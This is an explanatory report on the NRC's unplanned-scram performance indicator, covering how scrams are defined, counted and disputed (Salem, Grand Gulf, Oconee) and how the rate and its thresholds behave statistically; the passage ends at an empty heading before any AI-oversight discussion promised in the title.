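# Unplanned Reactor Scrams as a Safety Indicator: How the US Nuclear Regulator Counts Them and What AI Oversight Could Learn

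## Reactor scrams and the oversight process that counts them

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial power reactors, counts the unplanned scrams at each reactor, adjusts the count for the hours the reactor has run, and gives the result one of four colors. A poor color leads to more inspection. The NRC has used this measure, the scram indicator, since 2000 as part of the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for judging how safely companies run their plants. Because the indicator counts the times a safety system had to act, whether or not any harm was near, it could serve as a model for other technologies that rely on automatic safeguards, including AI systems.

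### Criticality and the scram

A power reactor gets its heat from fission. A neutron strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If on average exactly one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate. This condition is criticality, which a course from PDHengineer, a training provider, defines as a self-sustaining chain reaction. A critical reactor is simply one that is running, and its "critical hours" are the hours during which the chain reaction sustains itself.

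Control rods absorb neutrons, and when they are in the core, too few neutrons remain to keep the reaction going. Adding boric acid to the cooling water has the same effect, but changing the concentration normally takes several minutes, according to the PDHengineer course, so operators need the rods for anything faster. In a scram, the rods go in within seconds. According to the NRC's glossary page *Scram*, either an automatic system or a human operator can start the insertion, and a scram is also called a "reactor trip". Nobody is sure where the word "scram" comes from. Energy Encyclopedia's *Scram* mentions the popular story of an axe man at Enrico Fermi's first reactor, whose job was to cut the rope holding up the control rod, but describes ordinary slang for leaving in a hurry as the more likely source.

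A scram stops the fission chain reaction, but the reactor keeps producing heat. The fragments of split nuclei are radioactive, and their decay produces roughly 6 percent of full power just after shutdown, then less and less over hours and days. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts. So even after a successful scram, pumps must keep carrying heat away, and backup systems must take over if the normal cooling equipment is unavailable.

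Automatic scrams come from the reactor protection system, a set of instruments that track neutron level, coolant pressure, water level and other conditions. When a reading crosses a preset limit, the system inserts the control rods without waiting for a human decision. The cause is often far from the reactor core. The turbine may stop, the pumps that return water to make steam may fail, or the plant may lose power from the grid. Sometimes the only fault is in an instrument that has sent a false signal.

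Operators can also trip the reactor from the control room, with the same physical result as an automatic trip. Written procedures for alarms, abnormal conditions and emergencies direct them to do so in certain circumstances, and a crew that sees the water level falling toward the automatic limit may well trip the reactor before the level reaches it.

### Two readings of one event

A scram is good news because the safety system shut the plant down when it left its normal range, but it is also bad news because something upset the plant badly enough to require a shutdown. Which reading to use depends on what one wants to learn.

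Suppose a reactor scrams five times in a year and the scram system works each time. Engineers build these systems to fail extremely rarely, so five successes add almost nothing to what they already believed about the control rods. But at a plant where one upset a year would be ordinary, five reveal a good deal about the pumps, maintenance and training. A regulator who wants to know how well a company runs its plant will therefore learn more from how often the plant needs to scram than from whether the scrams work. In May 2000 the NRC (2000) recorded general agreement that scrams, automatic or manual, indicate challenges to the safety systems. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) gives the same reason for counting scrams and adds that the data are objective and leave little room for interpretation.

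A demand is an occasion when a safety system is called on to act, whether or not harm would have followed. A scram on a false signal is a demand, and so is a scram that averted a serious accident. The system can also fail to act on a demand. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* classes the "anticipated transient without scram", in which a foreseeable upset occurs and the scram system fails, among the worst-case accidents. How often such accidents happen depends on the number of demands and the chance of failure on each. A scram count gives information about the number of demands.

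The NRC's public guide *Reactor Oversight* (2000) describes initiating events as upsets that could lead to an accident if the plant's safety systems did not intervene. One initiating event can produce several demands. When a plant loses its grid supply, for example, the control rods have to go in, the emergency diesel generators have to start, and backup pumps have to run. Both terms apply to a scram. The NRC lists reactor trips among the initiating events because even a needless one disturbs the plant and leaves decay heat to remove.

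### From upsets to risk

Reactor upsets range from those that happen every year or so and rarely matter to grave ones that might happen once in a thousand years. Analysts compare them using core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged. Core damage does not necessarily release radioactivity, because the containment building may still hold. Core damage is too rare for anyone to measure its frequency by observation. If each of 100 reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, the fleet would average one such event in about a thousand years.

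Analysts therefore estimate core damage frequency with a model called a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the initiating events and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they work out which systems would have to respond, which combinations of failures would end in core damage, and how likely each combination is. They then multiply the event's frequency by the probability of each combination and add up the results for all events to get the core damage frequency.

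A small example, with invented figures, shows how scrams enter the sum. Suppose a reactor has one upset a year that requires backup cooling. The first backup system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and when it has failed, the second fails 1 time in 100. The contribution to core damage frequency is

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year.

If the company lets the upsets rise to three a year and changes nothing else, the figure triples, even though every upset may have ended safely.

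The 1 in 100 figure may be too low. If one maintenance error could disable both systems, the second might fail 1 time in 10 when the first has failed, making the result ten times higher. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, notes that risk assessments have consistently found that such shared-cause failures contribute significantly to risk. Travers also reports that about 15 percent of the events the NRC had analyzed as possible precursors of core damage differed in character from those the models typically contained. In the models, most of the risk often comes from rare initiating events, which a yearly count will seldom catch. Scrams are a first step in many accident sequences, but their number is at best a partial guide to how likely the later steps are.

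### Why the NRC replaced its earlier ratings

The NRC graded plants long before it used scram counts to do so. Lochbaum (2016) describes the first grading system in *Reactor Oversight Process*, a history written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit critical of the agency. Plants received an A, B or C, and the lowest grade, C, meant acceptable performance. The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had been getting B's before one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979.

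After that accident the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. A licensee is the company that holds the license to operate a reactor. Every 12 to 24 months the staff rated each plant in operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support, and wrote a narrative to accompany the ratings. The ratings ran from 1 to 3, and Lochbaum points out that 3 again meant acceptable. Senior NRC managers also met twice a year and put the plants that worried them on a "watch list".

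By the late 1990s the NRC's own staff was among the critics. Travers describes the existing processes as "overly subjective" and says outsiders sometimes could not follow or predict the agency's actions. King recalls that people viewed SALP as "inconsistent, highly subjective, and lacking transparency". Lochbaum complains instead that the ratings did not detect decline until it had gone very far. During the SALP years, more than three dozen reactors had to stay shut for over a year while workers fixed the accumulated safety problems, and the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the last ten years on the watch list.

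The staff's first proposed replacement, in March 1998, would have scored inspection findings and totaled the scores. The commissioners disliked both the scoring and the use of colors, although the final process did use colors. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed a rival plan built on objective indicators with fixed thresholds. After a four-day public workshop that autumn, the staff combined indicators with inspection in SECY-99-007, the founding document of the Reactor Oversight Process. William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent it to the commissioners in January 1999, and they approved its concepts that June (Vietti-Cook, 1999, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC tried the process at thirteen reactors on nine sites and extended it to all 103 operating reactors in April 2000.

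The regulated industry had proposed the indicators, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But the NRC's version was broader, with twenty indicators to the industry's eleven, and it kept inspection as a second source of evidence. During the consultation, one member of the public had warned that figures on system reliability do not accurately reflect long-standing design problems. Under the paper, inspectors would do much of the design checking. Travers did not promise to remove judgment altogether, since plants differ too much for that.

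Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, thinks the new process is far superior to the old ones. In its first sixteen years, only two reactors stayed shut for longer than a year, whereas under SALP there had been nearly two such cases annually. Lochbaum admits that the difference could also mean SALP was tougher. Plants had also been improving since the late 1980s, according to the NRC's own 2000 guide, so some of the decline in long shutdowns might have happened under any system.

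### Cornerstones, evidence and colors

The process divides safe operation into seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Four of them concern the reactor, and they follow the course an accident would take:

- **Initiating events:** keeping upsets infrequent.
- **Mitigating systems:** making sure that the equipment which responds to an upset is available and works.
- **Barrier integrity:** keeping sound the three barriers between the fuel and the public, which are the metal cladding of the fuel rods, the reactor vessel with its piping, and the containment.
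- **Emergency preparedness:** being ready to carry out the emergency plan if everything before it has failed.

The other three are public radiation safety, occupational radiation safety (the exposure of workers) and security. The NRC's inspectors look separately for influences that can weaken any of the seven, such as a workforce afraid to report problems.

Evidence on each cornerstone comes from performance indicators and inspection findings. Performance indicators are numbers that the licensee compiles and sends to the NRC every quarter; Lochbaum counted 17 of them in 2016. Inspection findings are deficiencies that NRC inspectors identify and rank by safety significance. Under a baseline inspection program at every plant, inspectors examine what the indicators leave out and check that the licensee has reported the indicators accurately. The more fully an indicator measures an area, the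 less inspectors need to examine it.

Both streams use the colors green, white, yellow and red. The wording differs between them, as the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*, the 2016 edition of its public guide, sets out:

| Color | Performance indicator | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Performance at the expected level; cornerstone objectives met | Very low safety or security significance |
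| White | Outside the expected range; objectives still met | Low to moderate significance |
| Yellow | Objectives met, with a minimal reduction in safety margin | Substantial significance |
| Red | Significant reduction in safety margin in the area measured | High significance |

Travers set the principle that crossing a threshold should mean the same thing in either stream, so that the NRC could combine the two when deciding how to respond. The equivalence is based on risk where the models allow it, and the founding paper associates the color bands with increases in core damage frequency. Where the models do not allow it, the thresholds are based on existing regulatory limits or professional judgment. The equivalence may not be obvious from the table's wording, which uses "minimal reduction" in one stream and "substantial significance" in the other.

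King reports that a staff review found the seven cornerstones still valid. In the same paper, King asks the commissioners to approve changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. King justifies the changes partly by the fall in scrams, whose yearly average since 2020 is about half that of the first five years of the process. With fewer inspection hours, the NRC would rely more on the indicators. In *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, gHale (2026) reported in September that the NRC had also proposed a broad overhaul of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight.

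The scram indicator belongs to the first cornerstone, along with two others defined in the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*. The scram indicator, IE01, is the number of unplanned scrams, manual and automatic, per 7,000 critical hours over the previous four quarters. A typical plant runs for about 7,000 hours in a year. A second indicator, IE03, counts unplanned power changes of more than 20 percent of full power, excluding scrams, so it captures upsets that did not lead to a shutdown. The complications indicator, IE04, counts unplanned scrams after which operators had to take additional actions to bring the plant under control.

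The three indicators overlap by design. Travers expected human error, poor procedures, failing equipment and faulty design to eventually cause scrams or power changes, so the NRC would not need a separate indicator for each cause. Floods, fires and broken coolant pipes are too rare to track by counting, so inspectors check the defenses against them directly. Only the scram indicator has thresholds for all four colors; the worst rating possible on the other two is white.

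## Deciding which shutdowns count

The NRC and the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) wrote the counting rules together in a guideline, NEI 99-02. Revision 8 has applied to the data since January 1, 2025, according to Benney (2024), *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*. The wording below comes from Revision 7, NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which applied for the previous eleven years. NEI's (2024) list of changes for Revision 8 includes none to the basic definition of an unplanned scram.

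### The definitions

A shutdown counts if it was an unplanned scram and the reactor was critical at the time. NEI defines a scram as a shutdown by "the rapid addition of negative reactivity by any means". Negative reactivity is whatever damps the chain reaction, so a shutdown with boron qualifies as a scram, as does one with control rods.

The outcome of one case, at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, depended on the word "rapid." On December 31, 2004, during the startup of Unit 3, a software error made the control system raise power unexpectedly from about 3 percent to 6 percent. When the crew lowered the power setting, the system drove a group of rods in at normal speed, overshot, and shut the reactor down. The plant acknowledged in its submission that this would be a scram under a conservative reading. The NRC ruled that it was not one, because rods moving at normal speed do not add negative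 reactivity rapidly. The ruling appears in the NRC's *Archived FAQs*, a collection of such decisions. The guideline also does not count a single rod that drops into the core, or a partial insertion that only reduces power, unless a full scram follows.

A scram is unplanned unless a normal operating or test procedure called for it as an intentional part of a planned operation or test. If a job unintentionally trips the reactor, the scram counts even if the crew knew beforehand that the chance of a trip was high.

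For counting purposes, a reactor is typically considered critical once a licensed operator declares it so. If an upset starts before then but the reactor is critical by the time it scrams, the scram still counts.

### What goes in and what stays out

The guideline seldom explains individual rules, but most of them follow from the indicator's stated purpose, which is to show how often initiating events occur. Scrams caused by equipment failure, human error or a false signal all count because each one disturbs the plant. Manual scrams also count when a procedure for alarms, abnormal conditions or emergencies requires them, although some in the industry warned in 2000 that counting manual scrams could sway operators' decisions, according to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000).

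Scrams also count regardless of fault. The August 2003 blackout scrammed several reactors whose owners had done nothing wrong. When the industry asked whether those scrams counted, the NRC said they did, because the guideline had no exemption for them. The indicator has to include them because it is meant to measure how often reactors suffer upsets, though one meant to grade companies might have left them out.

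The exclusions cover these cases:

- **Planned tests and operations.** The scram is what the crew set out to produce, so it is no sign of an upset.
- **Trips while the reactor is subcritical.** The indicator measures scrams during critical operation, and the chain reaction has already died away or has not yet started.
- **Normal shutdowns that end in a trip.** At some plants the ordinary procedure is to lower power gradually and then trip the reactor. Revision 7 excludes such a trip if it comes at or below 35 percent power and completes a planned shutdown under normal procedures.
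- **Anticipatory shutdowns.** A company may shut down ahead of a tornado, or a range fire that threatens its power lines. The stated reason for excluding these is that they are meant to reduce the impact of the external event.

The count also excludes some scrams during shutdowns required by the technical specifications, the part of a reactor's license that sets its operating limits. When equipment required by the specifications fails, the company has a fixed time to restore it or shut down the reactor. A scram at the end of the normal shutdown procedure does not count, but a scram does count if the crew starts it outside that procedure to avoid missing the deadline.

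The following shutdowns are invented, and the last two are borderline.

| Shutdown | Counts? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| At full power, a faulty sensor reports low water and the reactor trips automatically. The water level was normal. | Yes | Scrams from spurious signals count. |
| Operators trip the reactor at 15 percent power in a scheduled test of the protection system. | No | The scram was a planned part of a test. |
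| A range fire is moving toward the transmission lines, and the crew shuts the reactor down before it gets there. | No | The shutdown was anticipatory. |
| Technicians replace a circuit card at full power, knowing that this might trip the reactor. It does. | Yes | A likely scram is still unplanned if nobody intended it. |
| A crew is reducing power for refueling and plans to trip the reactor at 25 percent. At 30 percent an alarm sounds, and the alarm procedure tells the crew to trip at once. | Yes | An alarm procedure directed the trip. |
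| A backup pump fails and the crew cannot repair it within the allowed time. They reduce power by the normal procedure and trip the reactor at 20 percent. | No | The crew used the normal shutdown procedure to comply with the license. |

The refueling example looks like a planned shutdown that finished slightly early, and the NRC ruled on a similar real case in 2001. A crew had planned to trip the reactor at 25 percent power but did so at 28 percent, after a report from the field suggested equipment was about to fail. The report was wrong, and no automatic scram would have occurred. The NRC counted the trip anyway because the power level was above the one in the plant's own shutdown procedure. Under Revision 7, 28 percent is below the 35 percent ceiling, but the ceiling exempts only trips made in accordance with normal procedures.

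In the pump example, an equipment failure forced the reactor off line, but the shutdown does not add to the scram count. If the crew began a reduction of more than 20 percent of full power within 72 hours of discovering the fault, the company reports it as an unplanned power change. The scram count depends on which procedure the crew was following. Companies write those procedures for their own plants, so they have some influence over what counts, within the limits of the guideline.

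### Reporting and checking the numbers

Each licensee reports the number of unplanned scrams at each reactor in the quarter and the hours the reactor was critical. The data are due by the 21st day of the month after the quarter ends. If a licensee later finds an error that moves an indicator across a threshold, NEI tells it to send a correction as soon as practical. The licensee can correct smaller errors in the next quarterly report. Licensees don't have to recount old data when the rules change.

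Reporting is formally voluntary, and the NRC said in 2000 that every licensee takes part. According to the guideline, the data are still subject to 10 CFR 50.9, a federal regulation that requires information a licensee provides to the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects. This duty applies even to information the licensee did not have to provide, so a licensee that could in principle have declined to send a scram count must still make sure that any count it sends is accurate. Asked about data that were wrong because of missing information or willful acts, the NRC replied that the licensee must revise them once it knows the correct figures, whatever the cause.

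Hiding a scram would be hard because separate, mandatory rules require the company to notify the NRC when its protection system trips a critical reactor, unless the trip was part of a planned sequence. After a scram at the River Bend plant in Louisiana in May 2019, the crew completed the notification in two and a half hours. A company that omitted a scram from its quarterly data would therefore contradict its own event report.

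The NRC inspectors who check the reported indicators have access to the plant's records. The staff pulled the operating logs to settle a dispute over whether the River Bend scram was complicated. The company had said it finished responding to the scram before a second scram signal arrived. According to the NRC's *RBS Unplanned Scram May 2019* (2020), the logs showed that the crew was still following the scram response procedure when the second signal arrived. Inspectors can thus establish quite precisely what happened and when, but it may take longer to decide whether the event falls under a given rule.

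### How a disagreement becomes a rule

A licensee that is unsure how to count an event first tries to settle the question with the NRC's regional office. If they cannot agree, or if the licensee wants an exception for its own plant, it submits what the guideline calls a "frequently asked question" (FAQ), although many FAQs concern a one-time event. The submission gives the facts, the licensee's position and the NRC inspectors' view if it differs. NRC staff and industry representatives discuss it at public meetings, and the NRC decides.

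An answer becomes an addendum to the guideline once the NRC has approved and posted it, and licensees must read the two together to know the current rules. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* explains that the next revision incorporates the approved answers, which then move to an archive. NEI counted more than 50 answers between Revision 7 and September 2024. The process does not cover enforcement matters.

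### Salem: was the reactor critical?

On the night of November 22, 2003, operators began restarting Unit 2 at the Salem plant in New Jersey after refueling. They declared the reactor critical at 1:06 the next morning and later began physics tests at very low power. During the tests, a control rod dropped into the core. Data from the plant computer later showed that the reactor was already subcritical before the rod dropped.

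At 5:07 the crew opened the abnormal procedure for a dropped rod. It required them to insert all the rods if the reactor was subcritical, but not if it was still critical. They held a short briefing and tripped the reactor at 5:19.

The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant, wanted the scram counted because an abnormal procedure had directed it, and the guideline includes such scrams. The control room log recorded only that the reactor was critical, and physics tests keep a reactor at or very close to criticality. The inspectors also pointed out that many upsets push a reactor below criticality shortly before a scram, so excluding scrams for that reason would leave many genuine ones uncounted.

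PSEG, the company that ran Salem, replied that the guideline specifies scrams "while critical" throughout, from the definition to the calculation. PSEG said its supervisors had known the reactor was subcritical, which was why the procedure required them to insert the rods, and that tripping the reactor was just a conservative way to do it.

In April 2005, seventeen months after the event, the NRC agreed with PSEG that the scram did not count, because operators had determined that the reactor was subcritical before they tripped it. This reasoning also addressed much of the inspectors' worry, since in a typical upset at power nobody stops to establish that the reactor has gone subcritical before it scrams. But the ruling fits poorly with the definition, under which criticality typically begins when an operator declares it, because the Salem operators had declared it four hours earlier.

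### Grand Gulf: two scrams or one?

Grand Gulf, a single-reactor plant in Mississippi run by Entergy, shut down on February 22, 2020, to refuel and to replace its obsolete turbine controls, a project costing $160 million. The outage lasted 93 days. On May 25, soon after the restart, new speed probes touched a rotating wheel on the turbine shaft, and the resulting turbine trip scrammed the reactor. The vendor had set the gap between probe and wheel without checking how far the shaft would move. On August 8, a turbine control valve began to oscillate, and operators scrammed the reactor by hand. The engineers had not properly evaluated how vibration would affect the valve's actuator.

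In December Entergy asked the NRC to count these two scrams as one. Entergy's *GGNS Turbine Controls Upgrade Scrams One-Time Exemption* (2020) did not dispute that both met the definition, but argued that they had a common cause, a vendor's failure to validate its assumptions, and that the long outage had left the reactor with few critical hours, which inflated the rate. Entergy estimated that the pandemic had lengthened the outage by up to 33 days. It considered the result a false alarm, and the designers of the oversight process had wanted thresholds that would not produce many of those.

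Entergy also had precedents. The NRC had earlier let a licensee report several flaws in tornado protection, all found in one evaluation, as a single failure. It had also counted a series of power changes as one after a turbine control failure at Grand Gulf itself in 2016.

The NRC's Region IV office opposed the request. It said the upgrade comprised at least 23 separate modifications, and the scrams had come from different faults in different components. The scrams were also months apart, so each had separately disrupted a running plant, unlike the 2016 power changes, which all followed one failure. The region knew of no significant delay from the pandemic and attributed most of the overrun to problems with the valve modifications. Grand Gulf's estimated 5,528.6 critical hours for 2020 were low but not unusual for the plant, which had only 4,602.4 in 2016. It had scrammed 15 times since the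 start of 2016.

The region's strongest argument was that counting the two scrams as one could hide the failure of a review Entergy did between them. After the first scram, the company checked the rest of the upgrade for similar problems and concluded that nothing more needed fixing. Station management approved that conclusion on July 30, and the second scram came nine days later.

The staff decided that both scrams counted. Govan's summary of the January meeting lists this answer as tentative, and Govan (2021), *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Monthly Public Meeting*, records its final approval on February 24, 2021.

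Grand Gulf had five scrams in 2020, which at the estimated hours gives a rate of about 6.3, just over the yellow threshold of 6.0. Four scrams would have given about 5.1, which is white. On December 22, eleven days after the fifth scram, Entergy filed its request to exclude one that had happened more than four months earlier. The indicator went yellow for the fourth quarter.

Later evidence partly supported Entergy on the facts. Region IV had said that the two scrams had nothing in common except that they fell under the same project. But Entergy's analysis, which NRC inspectors reviewed, found that the year's scrams shared one root cause, which was too little technical rigor and management review in the turbine control project. The NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station* (2021) also traced a third scram, in November, to a design error in the same upgrade. The shared cause still does not justify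 Entergy's request. If one engineering weakness keeps shutting a reactor down, each upset is still real, and the company has a larger problem than a single unlucky event would suggest.

### The 2024 proposal

In 2024 NEI sent the NRC a white paper proposing clarifications to the scram indicator, to settle some of the recurring questions in advance. The proposals mainly addressed when a manual scram counts as part of a normal shutdown. One would have distinguished a scram made after the crew had taken the generator off the grid to shut down from one made because an upset had brought the plant to its scram criteria.

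Another concerned turbines returning from major maintenance. New seals can rub and make the turbine vibrate, and NEI wanted to separate trips for expected vibration during testing from trips for equipment failure. The issue had already led to a dispute at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, where operators tripped Unit 1 in May 2022 because of high turbine vibration after such work. The company asked for a one-time exemption, but the NRC staff held that the trip met the guideline's definition of an unplanned scram.

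NRC staff and industry representatives discussed the white paper at a public meeting on August 28, 2024. After questions and comments from the NRC, NEI removed its examples from the draft of Revision 8. The following month, NEI said the examples would be taken up again at workshops after the revision was out, perhaps as a new appendix. Revision 8 took effect without them. The ROP Task Force's *Approved FAQ Log* (2025), dated July 10, lists two newly approved answers, neither about the scram indicator.

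### How much room for interpretation is left?

King's 2026 paper to the commissioners describes scram data as objective and generally not open to interpretation. The small number of disputes supports this. Of the fifty-odd questions that went into Revision 8, six concern the scram indicator, and one of those is about critical hours. Region IV put the industry average at about 0.5 scrams per reactor. If that is a yearly figure, the fleet had several hundred scrams over the same period, and about one in a hundred led to a formal question. This count leaves out disagreements that a company and its regional office settled between themselves, so the true share of disputed scrams is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to contradict King.

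In some disputes, including those at Grand Gulf and Cook, the rule was clear enough and the companies wanted an exception to it. Florida Power & Light made a similar request after lightning and a grid disturbance scrammed Turkey Point Unit 3 in September 2023, although scrams from outside causes already counted under the answer on the 2003 blackout. Salem and Oconee are better evidence against King, because people there agreed on almost every fact and could still read the definition in two ways. The 2024 white paper also suggests that the industry found the line between a normal shutdown and a response to trouble unclear, and the NRC was not ready to accept NEI's examples of where it lay.

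"Generally" is therefore a fair word for the data as a whole, but it is less reassuring about a plant near a threshold. Such a plant has the strongest reason to contest a scram, because a single ruling can change its color. King's proposed cut in inspection hours would make each ruling matter more.

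## Calculating the rate and reading a small count

Once a company has settled which shutdowns count, the indicator takes one division. Add up the reactor's unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters, multiply by 7,000, and divide by the hours the reactor was critical in those quarters:

rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / critical hours

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), which took effect on the same day as Revision 8 of the guideline, gives the same formula as Revision 7.

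### The denominator

Dividing by critical hours makes it fair to compare reactors, or years, with different running times. Grand Gulf had three scrams in each of 2016, 2018 and 2019. According to the figures Region IV supplied for Entergy's exemption request, the reactor was critical for 4,602 hours in 2016, 6,058 in 2018 and 8,220 in 2019. The rates were 4.6, 3.5 and 2.6. The indicator turns white above 3.0, so three scrams were enough for white in 2016 and 2018 but not in 2019.

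The figure of 7,000 hours represents a typical year of operation, which NEI bases on about 80 percent availability in a year of 8,760 hours. It only sets the scale. If the NRC had used 8,760 instead, every rate and threshold would be about a quarter higher, so no reactor would change color.

Critical hours are a sensible measure of exposure, but the formula weights every hour equally. Restarts may well carry more risk per hour than steady running. Of Grand Gulf's five scrams in 2020, one came soon after the refueling outage and another during a startup in late August, when a feedwater valve failed. A scram also reduces the denominator, because the reactor accumulates no critical hours until the crew restarts it. Region IV attributed Grand Gulf's below-average hours in every year but 2019 to its scrams and unplanned shutdowns.

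When a reactor has few critical hours, a single scram can produce an alarming rate. One scram in 700 hours gives a rate of 10, well into yellow. The guideline therefore replaces the value with "N/A" if the reactor was critical for fewer than 2,400 hours, or 100 days, in the four quarters. At exactly 2,400 hours, one scram gives 2.9, just short of white, so a single scram can never change a reactor's color on its own. The company still reports the scrams and the hours, and the NRC's *Performance Indicators* page has a code for indicators with insufficient data. But a troubled reactor can lose its color by staying shut. One that scrams three times in 2,000 hours and then stays off for the rest of the year has no scram rate, and the NRC has to judge it by other means.

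### The guideline's example

NEI illustrates the calculation with a reactor whose record runs as follows:

| Quarter | Scrams in quarter | Critical hours in quarter | Scrams, four quarters | Critical hours, four quarters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, 1998 | 1 | 2,160 | 2 | 7,456 | 1.9 |
| 3rd, 1998 | 1 | 2,136 | 3 | 8,592 | 2.4 |
| 4th, 1998 | 2 | 2,136 | 5 | 8,568 | 4.1 |
| 1st, 1999 | 2 | 1,751 | 6 | 8,183 | 5.1 |

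The rate for the second quarter of 1998 was 2 × 7,000 / 7,456 = 1.88, which rounds to 1.9. The reactor had another scram in the third quarter, bringing the count to three. Total critical hours also rose, because the quarter that dropped out of the calculation had only 1,000. The rate was therefore 2.4, but it would have been 2.8 if the total hours had stayed the same. The reactor's indicator turned white in the fourth quarter.

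The guideline calls for rounding the rate to one decimal place, the same precision as the thresholds, and the rounding occasionally decides the color. Three scrams in 6,900 hours give a rate of 3.04, which rounds to 3.0 and is green, while three in 6,800 hours give 3.09, which rounds to 3.1 and is white.

### What the thresholds mean in scrams

The indicator turns white when the rate exceeds 3.0, yellow when it exceeds 6.0, and red when it exceeds 25.0. The NRC based the white threshold on industry experience and the other two on risk models. The next table shows which scram takes a reactor into each color.

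| Critical hours in four quarters | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (the whole year) | 4th | 8th | 32nd |
| 7,000 | 4th | 7th | 26th |
| 4,500 | 2nd | 4th | 17th |
| 2,400 | 2nd | 3rd | 9th |

Thirty-two scrams a year is one every eleven days, and a reactor that scrammed that often could not be critical all year. If each scram kept it down for two days, 27 scrams would be enough for red, which is hardly more plausible. Commissioner Dicus pointed out in 1999 that the staff's own paper, from Travers, called a value above 25 realistically unachievable. For a reactor that runs nearly all year, the important threshold is between the third scram and the fourth.

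### How much could be luck?

One scram more or less is a small difference, and a well-run reactor can have an unlucky year. To estimate how often, suppose that scrams come at random at a steady average rate, and that one scram makes the next neither more nor less likely. The number in a year then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k scrams is

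P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. For an average of one scram a year, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three scrams are 36.8, 36.8, 18.4 and 6.1 percent. The remaining 1.9 percent is the probability of four or more.

The same calculation for other averages, with the reactor critical all year, gives these results:

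| True average per year | No scrams | One to three | Four or more (white or worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 35% |

The "true average" is what the reactor would show over a very long time if nothing about it changed. Nobody can observe it directly.

False alarms are rare on these assumptions. If Region IV's industry average of 0.5 is treated as a yearly figure, a fleet of 100 reactors would produce a false white at the year-end reading about once in six years. At an average of one scram per reactor, it would produce about two every year. The NRC takes a reading every quarter, so a reactor's chance of at least one false white during the year is somewhat higher. It is less than four times as high because the readings share most of their data.

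Missed deterioration is much more common. A reactor that averages three scrams a year, six times the industry average, still has a 65 percent chance of being rated green on any one reading. A reactor that averages two is as likely to go a year without a scram as to be rated white.

A white rating is therefore much stronger evidence than a green one. In a fleet of 90 good reactors that average one scram a year and 10 bad ones that average three, a typical year-end reading would flag three or four of the bad reactors as white or worse, along with about two of the good ones. About two-thirds of the flagged reactors would be bad, but six or seven of the 10 bad reactors would be green. If the good reactors averaged 0.5 scrams a year, nearly all the flagged reactors would be bad, but just as many bad reactors would be green.

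Analysts can also estimate the true average from the count. *POET Methodology*, a guide from the nuclear workers' website NukeWorker, does this for initiating events, using a method from the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), which was written for the NRC. If the reactor's own record is the only evidence, four scrams in a full year of operation give a 90 percent range of about 1.7 to 8.5 for the true average. A year without scrams gives a range from almost zero to 1.9. The ranges overlap, so zero scrams at one reactor and four at another, enough for a white rating, do not quite prove that the reactors differ. The method can also include the industry's record, which moves the estimate for an extreme year closer to the industry norm.

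A reactor's chance of turning white changes unevenly as its running time shortens, because scrams come in whole numbers. A reactor that averages one scram in a full year of operation has a 2 percent chance of turning white if it runs all year, but a 9 percent chance if it runs for 4,500 hours, when two scrams are enough. At 2,400 hours the chance falls to 3 percent, because two scrams are still needed and there is less time for them to happen. A reactor with three times that scram rate has a 20 percent chance of turning white at 2,400 hours, compared with 35 percent over a full year. Near the minimum running time, the indicator therefore gives more false alarms and misses more reactors with high scram rates than it does over a full year.

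### When scrams are not independent

The Poisson figures hold only if scrams are independent, but one unrepaired fault can cause several. Suppose a fault develops on average once every two years and causes two scrams in quick succession before anyone fixes it. The reactor still averages one scram a year, but two faults are enough to reach four scrams. The chance of that in a given year is about 9 percent, compared with 2 percent for independent scrams.

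At Grand Gulf, for example, NRC inspectors linked four of the five scrams in 2020 to deficiencies in the turbine control system. They also found that the company's remedies for earlier scrams of this kind had not prevented more.

To support its point about low critical hours, Entergy quoted a warning in the NRC's founding paper that rate indicators are prone to false positives after an extended outage. The warning is sound, and the low hours did push Grand Gulf's rate from white into yellow, since five scrams in 7,000 hours would have given 5.0. But five scrams in 5,529 critical hours are still hard to attribute to ordinary bad luck. If the reactor's true average had been one scram per full year of operation, the chance of five or more independent scrams in that time would have been about 0.05 percent. Even with an average of two, it would have been under 1 percent.

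Clustering therefore produces more white ratings than the Poisson table suggests, but the extra ratings, like Grand Gulf's, are not necessarily false alarms.

One event can also scram several reactors at once, as the 2003 blackout did. The blackout added only one scram to each affected reactor's total, but any reactors already at three could have turned white together. Anyone who read those ratings as independent signs of decline would have counted the same grid failure several times.

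### What the rolling window does

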